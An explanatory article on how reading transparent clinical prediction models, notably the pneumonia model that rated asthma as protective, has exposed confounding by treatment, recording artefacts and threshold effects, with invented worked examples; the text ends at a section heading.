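# Cases where inspecting a transparent model exposed dangerous learned patterns

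## What does it mean to inspect a transparent model?

A predictive model is a calculation that uses facts about a person to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a hospital patient will die of an infection or a defendant will miss a court date. Analysts usually build one by running an algorithm on training data, which are past records that include the outcome. Hospitals use the estimates to help decide whom to admit, and judges use them to help decide whom to release before trial.

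A transparent model is one whose whole calculation a person can read. Such models, also called "interpretable", "intelligible" or "glass-box", range from a points score on a card to a sum of several dozen curves. The opposite is a black box, which *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret, though a secret model may be quite simple.

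Fully inspecting a transparent model means reading every term in it. A learned pattern is a relation between an input and the prediction that the model took from its training data. People who read every term have sometimes found a learned pattern that fit the records well but would have hurt people if anyone had acted on it. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

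### From inputs to a prediction

Logistic regression is a simple transparent model. It multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the products to a constant. The total, which can be any number, is the log odds, or the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind the pneumonia example, calls this total the risk score. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, −1 gives about 27% and −2 about 12%.

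A points score is the same kind of model with small whole-number weights and only a few inputs. (Much of the literature calls this form a "risk score" too.) *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) reproduces a medical example, the CHADS2 score for stroke, and says the form is appealing because people can make quick predictions by simple arithmetic, without a calculator. Rudin prints a five-line score for the risk that police arrest someone within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A table beside it converts the total to a probability: −1 point means 11.9%, 1 point means 50%, and 4 points mean 95.3%. Subtracting 1 from the points and applying the log-odds formula gives exactly those percentages, so the card is a logistic regression. Rudin cautions, however,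 that just rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to give an inaccurate score.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements rather than a sum, and the first statement that fits a person decides the prediction. In Rudin's example, the first rule predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. The second predicts it for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third for anyone with more than three. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Each rule applies only to people who fit none of the rules above it, so a reader can't judge a rule in the middle of the list on its own.

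A straight-line weight is a poor description of many medical measurements. Body temperature is dangerous at both ends, and a single weight cannot express that. A generalized additive model (GAM) therefore gives each input a curve in place of a weight, and some versions add terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this formula, y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The function g converts that probability into log odds. The constant b₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for two inputs together, which a reader can view as a heat map. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the formula reduces to logistic regression.

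An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes the fitting as a round robin. The algorithm cycles repeatedly through the inputs, fitting a shallow tree on one input at a time to reduce the remaining error. The trees for each input add up to a single stepped curve. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the EBM as software, explains that after fitting, each curve acts as a lookup table and a prediction is a sum of lookups.

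Caruana and colleagues call the form with pairs GA2M. Their procedure first builds the best model from one-input terms, then ranks all pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they account for and keeps the top few. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, and they kept ten. They also shift each term so that it averages zero over the training data. A positive value is therefore worse than average and a negative value is better, and an editor can delete a term without biasing the predictions as a whole.

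### A worked example

A hypothetical EBM predicts the risk of death within a month of a broken hip. Its baseline score is −2.2, which means a risk of about 10%. The patient is 84 and has low blood oxygen and diabetes. For simplicity, the diabetes term is zero for everyone without the disease.

| Term | Contribution | Running risk score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |
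| Age 84 | +0.6 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Low blood oxygen | +0.8 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Diabetes | −0.5 | −1.3 | 21% |

In the last line, the negative weight on diabetes lowers this patient's predicted risk from 31% to 21%. If the ward reserves close monitoring for patients above 25%, she would miss out on it because she has an additional disease. On a plot of the model, this pattern appears as one step below the zero line, no more conspicuous than any other.

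The size of the diabetes term is also easy to misjudge. Contributions add in log odds, so −0.5 always multiplies the odds by about 0.61, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability. The term lowers this patient's probability by ten percentage points, but it would lower the probability of someone at the baseline only from 10% to about 6%.

The minus sign may mean that diabetic patients on these wards get closer attention, or the training data may have held so few of them that the step is noise. The curve shows exactly what the model computes but not the reason for it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such terms as causes, because adding or removing an input and retraining changes the curves of correlated inputs. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), an engineering paper that uses EBMs, similarly cautions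 that an expert's domain knowledge need not justify what an accurate and transparent model displays.

Terms for pairs of inputs also make a model harder to inspect. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that when a model has such terms, there is more than one way to split an effect between terms. Part of the diabetes effect could be in a heat map of diabetes against age, and someone who looked only at the one-input curves would get the effect's size wrong, or even its sign.

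### What the usual accuracy measures test

One of the two properties that developers mostly report for a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUC would not change, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

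Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart risk that researchers tested on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for the well-calibrated model and 0.776 for the other, which overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other would select 206.

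Both measures compare predictions with records, so a model can do well on both even when the records are misleading. One way records can mislead is that the target, the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, often stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the examples of graduation for academic success and hospital readmission for quality of care. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives the examples of arrest for crime and medical spending for medical need. The statistics may not show the gap between the target and what it stands in for. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) explains that people who seldom see a doctor are seldom diagnosed with diabetes, so a model can be well calibrated to diagnoses and still underestimate the true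 risk for racial minorities.

A model can also learn a dangerous pattern through confounding by treatment, where a group of patients looks low-risk in the data because it received better care, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia records. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) analyze the general problem in *Prediction meets causal inference*. Suppose developers follow patients for years and ignore any treatment started during that time. If the treatment works, the predicted risk will be lower than the risk without treatment. A doctor who mistakes the prediction for the untreated risk may then withhold the treatment that lowered it.

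More testing of the same kind may not expose such a mistake. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, imagine a model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors who trust it stop offering those patients radiotherapy, thinking they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients die sooner without it, and the model still looks accurate because it predicted short survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally characterizes such models.

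Finally, an input can be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about another trait. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a postal code is a proxy for ethnicity. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) between an input's capacity to reveal the trait and the model's actual use of that input. In a linear model, a reader can see the use from the size of the input's weight. The formula doesn't show the capacity, so the reader has to know something about the city to recognise it.

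### Reading, explaining and auditing

Full inspection requires a transparent model, but other ways of examining a model do not. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to summarize why an opaque model gave its output. Usually that method is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation can never be perfect, because a perfect one would be the same as the original and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even where the outputs agree, the imitation may reach them through inputs that the black box does not use. Rudin's distinction between a model and an explanation of it is sound, because a person who reads an EBM reads the calculation itself rather than an approximation of it. Rudin is arguing for a cause, though, and a rough summary could still help a developer find a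 serious fault.

An outcome audit examines a model's outputs without looking inside it. The auditor compares predictions or errors across groups, such as men and women, to see whether one group fares worse. This works on any model whose outputs the auditor can obtain. Weerts and colleagues see the same choice in discrimination law, where a claimant can avoid hard technical questions about causation and interpretability by challenging a system's effects rather than its reasons. An outcome audit does not identify the source of a disparity. Liu and colleagues observe that audits have exposed harms in working systems, but that the sources vary widely, from an inappropriate target to biased data, and so do the remedies.

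Transparency also does not guarantee that anyone inspects the whole model. The second model in Caruana and colleagues' paper, which predicts hospital readmission, has more than 4,000 terms. All of them are open to view, but the paper examines only the predictions for three patients and shows the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. Those contributions are exact, so this is better than a post-hoc explanation, but it would have missed a harmful term that none of the three patients triggered.

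### Five kinds of fault

The faults that turn up in predictive models fall into five kinds:

1. A true correlation that is wrong for the intended use, such as low mortality in a group that doctors treat aggressively.
2. An artefact of how people recorded the data, such as a 0 that means "nobody took this measurement".
3. A proxy for a protected trait, such as a postal code that carries information about ethnicity.
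4. A badly chosen target, such as medical spending in place of medical need.
5. An error in the software that computes the prediction.

Unlike the software error, all the other faults are part of the model. The algorithm learned them or a designer built them in, so anyone who works through the formula by hand will reproduce them. With a software error, the formula can be sound while the program computes something else, so reading the formula won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires calculating a few predictions independently and comparing them with the program's output. A transparent model lets an outsider do this, and a short points score makes it easy. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building such scores, lists this ease of checking among their advantages.

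## What happened in the pneumonia case?

The pneumonia model came out of an effort to save money. In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center brought doctors who studied pneumonia together with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon to identify patients who could safely be treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) put the cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of home care.

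A doctor who was unsure about a patient would consult the model. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few facts about the patient and that a doctor can work out on paper. So the researchers wanted simple models from the start, for convenience rather than safety.

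### The data and the competing models

The first database held records of 14,199 adults who were inpatients with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The prediction target was death in hospital, and about 11% of the patients died.

Ambrosino's team used a program that writes if-then rules. One rule rates patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk. A second program then chose among the rules using weights for two errors, rating a patient who dies as low risk and rating a survivor as high risk. With equal weights, the chosen rules rated 98.9% of the test patients as low risk, and 9.8% of those died. With 30 times as much weight on the first error, the chosen rules rated 35% as low risk, and 1% of those died, about the rate the project's doctors wanted. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, although the second set of rules was clearly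 more useful.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the same patients, including rules, logistic regression and a neural network, a black box whose layers of weighted sums are too complex to read. The researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. Whether they took 10% of the patients or 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that they would need at least 27,419 test patients to distinguish logistic regression reliably from any of the other models, but they had 4,352. On this database, the neural network had little advantage over the other models. Cooper and colleagues also noted that it is hard to inspect what a trained neural network has learned, or to add medical knowledge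 that the data lack.

A bigger problem with the database was that everyone in it was in hospital. The models could predict who would die with hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know who would die without it. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They added that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that such a trial would be unethical.

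The assumption is reasonable for an otherwise healthy 25-year-old but fails for any group of patients who survive because of their hospital care.

### The asthma rule

Caruana (2017), one of the project's machine-learning researchers, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next meeting, the team asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted asthmatics with pneumonia immediately, possibly straight into intensive care. People with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner.

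None of the project's three papers described here includes this rule. They mention asthma only in lists of inputs, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts, which differ slightly. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues stated as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in 2017 Caruana described this as the doctors' educated guess. Neither account mentions a count of how many asthmatics went there. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same hospital records for the 2015 paper.

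### Why the project turned down the neural nets

The neural nets were the obvious candidates for the project's planned clinical trial because they were the most accurate models. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team decided the nets were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Because the model was transparent, anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or to a positive number.

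No one saw the pattern in the neural nets. The 2015 paper says that if the rule program had learned it, the nets "certainly" had too. Caruana wrote "probably" in his slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). This is a sensible inference, since the nets trained on the same records with asthma among their inputs and were flexible enough to fit anything the rules could. But none of these accounts reports a test of it.

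Caruana and colleagues explain that the team rejected the neural nets because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had missed. The asthma problem itself could be fixed, since the team knew several ways to correct a net that underestimated the risk to asthmatics. Their hypothetical example of a hidden pattern is pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a net could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home, and nobody would know to look for the error. The fear was reasonable, and the 2015 reanalysis partly confirmed it by finding similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that the original project had not noticed.

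The neural net never went into use. None of these accounts describes an asthmatic whom any of the models harmed.

### The gap between 0.77 and 0.86

The 2015 paper cites AUCs of 0.86 for the neural net and 0.77 for logistic regression to illustrate how much accuracy the project gave up. These figures come from a different group of patients and overstate the loss.

Between 1991 and 1994, a second study enrolled 2,287 pneumonia patients, some of them treated at home, at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues used these records to predict dire outcomes, which they defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The best model averaged the predictions of ten neural nets with 15,104 weights each. The researchers also trained these nets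 to predict related facts, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, because learning those can help with the main task. With 1,601 training cases, the averaged model reached an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

However, the same regression method had scored 0.829 with only half as many training cases. More data should not make a model that much worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way they chose inputs may have caused the drop. A readable model of just 35 rules scored 0.851, which was about 0.01 below the neural nets rather than 0.09, and the difference was not statistically significant.

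The asthma rule probably does not come from these patients either. The 2005 paper lists the inputs each final model used, and asthma is not among the 22 in the rules or the 102 in the logistic regression. This may be partly because the two databases define a bad outcome differently. An asthmatic who went to intensive care with respiratory failure and recovered counts as a survivor in the first database but as a dire outcome in the second. The best-known pattern and the best-known accuracy gap seem to come from different datasets, and combining them into one story makes the choice between models look starker than it was.

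In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, recommend the neural net. They do not mention asthma or a decision to reject the nets. They estimate that following the net's advice would reduce admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save patients with pneumonia in American emergency departments, and their insurers, about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. The net would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of those had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they do not know how those patients would have done at home, and assume that they would have done just as well. The asthma rule had given reason to doubt this assumption ten years earlier.

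### The 2015 reanalysis

Caruana and colleagues went back to the data on the 14,199 inpatients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They kept the original split into 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients and fitted a GA2M, the additive model with curves and two-input terms. The model had 46 inputs and 56 terms.

The GA2M's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and are too complex to read. The results table doesn't include neural nets, but the paper says elsewhere that their AUC on this database had been about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M.

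The asthma term was negative. The same pattern had now appeared in three kinds of transparent model trained on these records, so it was not a quirk of the rule program. This agreement doesn't make the doctors' explanation more certain, because all three models learned from the same patients and none could show why the asthmatics had survived. The paper had space for only 28 of the 56 terms, and asthma is the second.

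### How good care makes a group look safe

Confounding by treatment is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 100 have asthma. Its doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care, and five of these patients die. The other 900 get a mixture of ward care and home treatment, and 108 die. Suppose we could also find out what would have happened if the hospital had sent everyone home.

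| Group | Death rate with current care | Death rate if sent home | Deaths that current care prevents, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| No asthma | 12% | 15% | 3 |

A model can learn only from the first column of death rates, because the second never happened. Logistic regression with asthma as its single input would fit a constant of −1.99 and an asthma weight of −0.95, which give death rates of 12% without asthma and 5% with it. These predictions are correct, and data from another million patients under the same care would confirm them.

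Now the hospital decides to send home anyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. All 100 asthmatics go home, and 20 of them die instead of five. The hospital still treats the other group, even though care prevents only three deaths per 100 patients there, compared with 15 per 100 among asthmatics. In a realistic model with dozens of inputs, the asthma weight would change the decision only for patients whose predicted risk it moved across the threshold, as the diabetes weight did for the hip-fracture patient.

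The general form is short. For patients with a given set of inputs x, let p₁(x) be their risk with intensive care and p₀(x) their risk without it, and let π(x) be the fraction of them who get it. If doctors choose between such patients on nothing that affects their risk, a perfectly fitted model predicts

f(x) = π(x) · p₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) · p₀(x)

The decision about care depends on the benefit, p₀(x) − p₁(x), which can't be calculated from f(x) alone. Where every patient in a group gets the care, π(x) is 1 and the records contain no data for estimating p₀(x).

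Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics with pneumonia have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. This is very plausible as medical judgement, but the database held only inpatients. The most important figure, the risk for asthmatics who stayed at home, was therefore never measured.

### Repairing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues mention several possible repairs for a neural net, all with drawbacks. The team could have retrained the net on patients without asthma, but it would then have had no evidence about asthmatics. The hospital would have needed a separate policy for them, such as admitting them all.

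The team could also have removed asthma from the inputs, but the asthmatics and their low death rate would still have been in the training data. Wheezing was another input, so a net trained without the asthma input may instead learn that wheezing lowers risk. In his slides, Caruana insists that potentially offending inputs must stay in the model.

The oddest option was to relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died. The net would then rate asthmatics as high risk and the hospital would admit them, but the net's scores for them would no longer estimate their probability of death. As the paper acknowledges, this confuses needing care with dying.

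An editor can delete the asthma term from the GA2M or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Removing the asthma input before training could lead the model to attribute some of asthma's effect to wheezing. Deleting the term after training makes this less likely, because the model learned its other terms with asthma included.

In the invented hospital, setting the asthma weight to zero would raise the prediction for asthmatics from 5% to 12%. That is high enough to keep them in hospital, but well short of the 20% who would die at home. To get 20%, the editor would have to change the weight from −0.95 to +0.61. The 20% comes from the column that nobody can observe, so in a real hospital the editor would have to guess it.

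The doctors' two explanations also imply different risks for asthmatics who are sent home. If asthmatics survived only because of intensive care, their low risk would disappear once they were sent home. If they survived partly because they came in earlier, when they were less ill, some of the low risk would remain, and a large positive weight would overstate the danger. The records contain a single asthma effect, and a reader can't tell from the model how much of it comes from each cause.

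Correcting the asthma weight would also make the model score worse on the usual tests. With asthma as the only input, the original model has an AUC of 0.53 on the hospital's records. Changing the weight from negative to positive reverses the ranking and lowers the AUC to 0.47, which is worse than guessing. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUC would pick the dangerous one.

### When people act on the predictions

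*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, examines what happens to such measures once a model is in use. It defines harmful self-fulfilling prophecies as models that still discriminate between patients at least as well as before, but whose use leaves a group of patients worse off.

The asthma model would not have been one of these, as the invented hospital makes clear. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is

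AUC = ½ + ½ · (share of deaths in the higher-rated group − share of survivors in the higher-rated group)

At first, patients without asthma account for 108 of 113 deaths and 792 of 887 survivors, which gives the AUC of 0.53. After the hospital sends the asthmatics home, patients without asthma account for 108 of 128 deaths and 792 of 872 survivors, and the AUC falls to 0.47. The model is also no longer calibrated, because it predicts that 5% of asthmatics will die and 20% do. A hospital that kept checking the model would discover the problem, but only after it had caused deaths.

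The result is different if the hospital withholds care from the patients with the worst predictions, perhaps because it thinks treating them is futile. If it sends home the 900 patients without asthma and keeps the asthmatics in intensive care, deaths among the 900 rise from 108 to 135, and the AUC rises slightly, from 0.531 to 0.537. No hospital would do this, but the example uses the same numbers as before. The model appears to predict slightly better because acting on its predictions caused 27 more deaths. The imagined lung cancer model does harm in the same way, by leading doctors to withhold radiotherapy.

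If doctors mistakenly withhold treatment from patients because a model rated them as safe, the resulting deaths count as evidence against the model, but if they withhold it because the model rated the patients as sure to die, the deaths make the model look accurate.

Checking calibration after deployment is of limited help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because outcomes have not changed. If a model helps doctors save lives, its predictions will stop matching actual death rates, because it learned from the earlier, higher ones. A hospital that finds a mismatch therefore knows that something has changed, but still has to find out whether patients are better or worse off.

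A trial can answer that more directly. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This avoids the ethical problem of choosing at random which patients to send home. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors who had a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources without harming their patients' well-being.

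That is encouraging, but a trial of this size could easily miss a danger to a small group. In the invented hospital, sending the asthmatics home raises the overall death rate from 11.3% to 12.8%. With about 870 patients in each arm of the trial, that is roughly 98 deaths versus 112, a difference that could well be due to chance. To detect the danger, the researchers would have to compare the asthmatics separately, which would require them to suspect asthma already, as someone who had read the model would have reason to do.

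Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on who is using the model. Caruana points out that an insurance company wants to know how many customers will die given the care they actually receive, because it has to set prices and put money aside. For the insurer in the invented example, 5% is the right figure for asthmatics, and a model repaired to predict 20% would be wrong. But the 5% figure is right only while hospitals keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. If a hospital starts using the unrepaired model to decide admissions, both the hospital's predictions and the insurer's will be wrong.

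## What other patterns have turned up in medical models, and can they be repaired?

Caruana and colleagues found that, in the pneumonia model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, as asthma did. Caruana's later slide deck, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds heart disease and obstructed airways.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an EBM to the same hospital records. They estimate that a history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, compared with 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung disease. For a patient at the average risk of about 11%, a 30% cut in the odds lowers the predicted risk to about 8%.

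The suspected fault is again confounding by treatment, since people with bad lungs or chest pain may get earlier and more extensive care. Caruana and colleagues only "suspect" this and would investigate before removing either term. Lengerich and colleagues are more confident, and report that the associations appear whatever type of model they fit. That makes the correlation solid for these patients, but it doesn't identify the cause. None of the model's 46 inputs records a treatment, so the model can't be used to test this explanation. The cause could also be more mundane. For example, confused patients may be unable to report past chest pain, which would put some of the sickest people in the group without it.

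### Measurements that nobody took

Most patients in the pneumonia records have a blood urea nitrogen (BUN) of 0. A healthy level is 10 to 20, and a high one can mean kidney damage. A 0 means that staff didn't run the test or assumed the result was normal. The model rates these patients as low risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

This is almost certainly an artefact of how people recorded the data, but it is useful information as long as doctors keep the same habits. A hospital that tested everyone would have no zeros, and sick patients would look safer at an overstretched hospital that skipped the test.

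The heart rate curve is high for very slow and very fast rates and nearly flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the database had no recorded rates in that range, which includes nearly every healthy adult, so that part of the curve isn't based on any data. Staff had apparently entered 0 for all patients in the range, and 91% of patients have a 0.

This is the most certain of the model's faults, because anyone can confirm it by counting records. It could also cause harm. If another hospital entered a true heart rate of 80, the model would return whatever value the fitting algorithm had left there. The test patients came from the same database and their records had the same gap, so the usual accuracy tests couldn't have exposed the problem.

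Analysts can create a similar artefact when they fill in missing values. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of GAM to intensive care records. One input measured how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve for it drops sharply at exactly 332. Staff usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflects the fairly healthy patients who were assigned that value, though possibly none of them had it.

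A GAM built from splines, which are smooth curves, can't drop that abruptly. Its curve is distorted from 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of patients who really had those values, so it does more harm here than the curve with the abrupt drop.

Caruana's slides advise against filling in missing values at first, and recommend giving them a separate code instead. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), which studies post-hoc explanations, recommends filling them in several times and carrying the uncertainty into the interpretation. A separate code helps people who read the curves because patients who weren't measured appear as a separate step.

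### Ages 67, 86 and 100

In the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk score for age is flat until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The curve jumps slightly at 67 and 86 and falls after 100.

Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, because the error bars there are fairly narrow. They suggest as a possibility that retirement at around 65 changed people's activity, their insurance and how early they sought care, although the jump comes about two years after that age. If they are right, the model has learned a real effect of American retirement that may not hold in another country or decade.

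They are less sure about the jump at age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model, since the error bars are wider at that age. They propose refitting the model on other samples to see whether the jump persists.

They believe the fall after 100 least. Few patients were over 95, and the error bars are wide enough for the true line to be flat. They attribute the fall to mild overfitting, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some people may be genetically equipped for a long life. Overfitting means the model has learned a chance pattern in the training records that new patients would not repeat, and it isn't one of the five kinds of fault described earlier.

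A pattern that arises by chance can still do harm if someone acts on it. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) examined an EBM trained on the same pneumonia records. In that model, the predicted probability of death rises by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, and patients over 100 get about the same score as patients 30 years younger. The physicians they worked with feared that such a model would deprive very old people of care.

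The logistic regression from the original project could not have learned the jump at 86 or the fall at 100. Medical experts had grouped age into bands for it, the last two being 84 to 88 and 89 and over, and the model gave everyone in a band the same age-related risk. The newer model's curves made it more accurate but also created more places where errors could occur.

### Jumps at treatment thresholds

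Caruana notes in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues searched systematically for such jumps in a paper first released as the preprint *Death by Round Numbers* (2022). They used the pneumonia records and three collections of intensive care stays from one Boston hospital, which contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations and together span about three decades.

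They fitted an EBM to each dataset and tested every curve for two shapes. One is a sudden step. For each step in a curve f they drew a second curve f̃, which replaces the step with a straight line between its neighbours, and compared how well each one fits the patients' outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

Here X is the inputs and Y is the outcomes. A positive T favours the step. Refitting the model on 100 resampled datasets shows how stable the result is. The second shape is a hump, where risk rises with a measurement and then falls. Valleys, where risk falls and then rises, were ignored because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

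The formula from the asthma case shows why a treatment threshold would produce a step. It averages p₁, the risk with treatment, and p₀, the risk without it, weighted by π, the share of patients who get the treatment. Suppose both risks change smoothly, but doctors treat nobody below some round number and everybody above it. At that number π jumps from 0 to 1, and the predicted risk falls by p₀ − p₁, the benefit of treatment at that point. If the threshold were in the best place, the benefit there would be zero and the curve would have no step. So a downward step suggests that patients just below the threshold would also gain from treatment. Where doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the step spreads into a hump. Lengerich and colleagues got both shapes in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict and loose thresholds.

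Sodium in the blood is their best real example. In all three intensive care datasets, predicted risk rises as sodium goes above the healthy range of 135 to 145, then starts to fall at 150, the threshold for moderate excess. Patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In the newest dataset, which includes treatments, doctors give more water and electrolytes from about the same point. For creatinine, another marker of kidney trouble, predicted risk peaks between 3 and 5 and then falls. Use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6.

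Changes over time also fit the explanation. In the oldest intensive care data, risk rises steeply as BUN goes from 20 to 35, but most of that rise is gone in the newest data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, though one at 80 remains. Treatment has changed since the early 2000s while kidneys have not, although the hospital's mix of patients may also have changed.

Steps in a model's curve are weaker evidence of treatment effects when no treatment record supports them. In one of the same intensive care datasets, Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, and they attribute the dips to treatment thresholds. They then kept the real inputs but generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, so the data contained no treatment effect. The tree-based models, including the EBM, still produced a jump at 225 and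 a drop at 175. The steps may therefore come partly from how blood pressure readings cluster, and at least two of the three dips are poor evidence about doctors' treatment decisions.

In the pneumonia data, the step in the BUN curve near 40 is sharper for men than for women, and Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors follow the threshold more strictly for men. That is possible, but two curves alone are weak evidence for it. The team acknowledges that some steps may reflect sparse data and that proving a causal link would take prospective studies. Formal statistics for curves like these are a current research topic, as the title of *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) indicates.

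Other researchers find the same kind of finding reassuring. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* presents a method for learning readable formulas with cut-points in clinical units, so that a doctor can compare each cut-point with the official guideline. The paper treats a blood pressure cut-point near the guideline's figure as a sign that the formula is plausible. But if doctors follow the guideline, the data reflect their decisions, and the cut-point may only mark where they start treatment. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* offers a third possibility, that published cut-points often just mark the middle of the sample researchers happened to study.

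### When a strange term is not a wrong one

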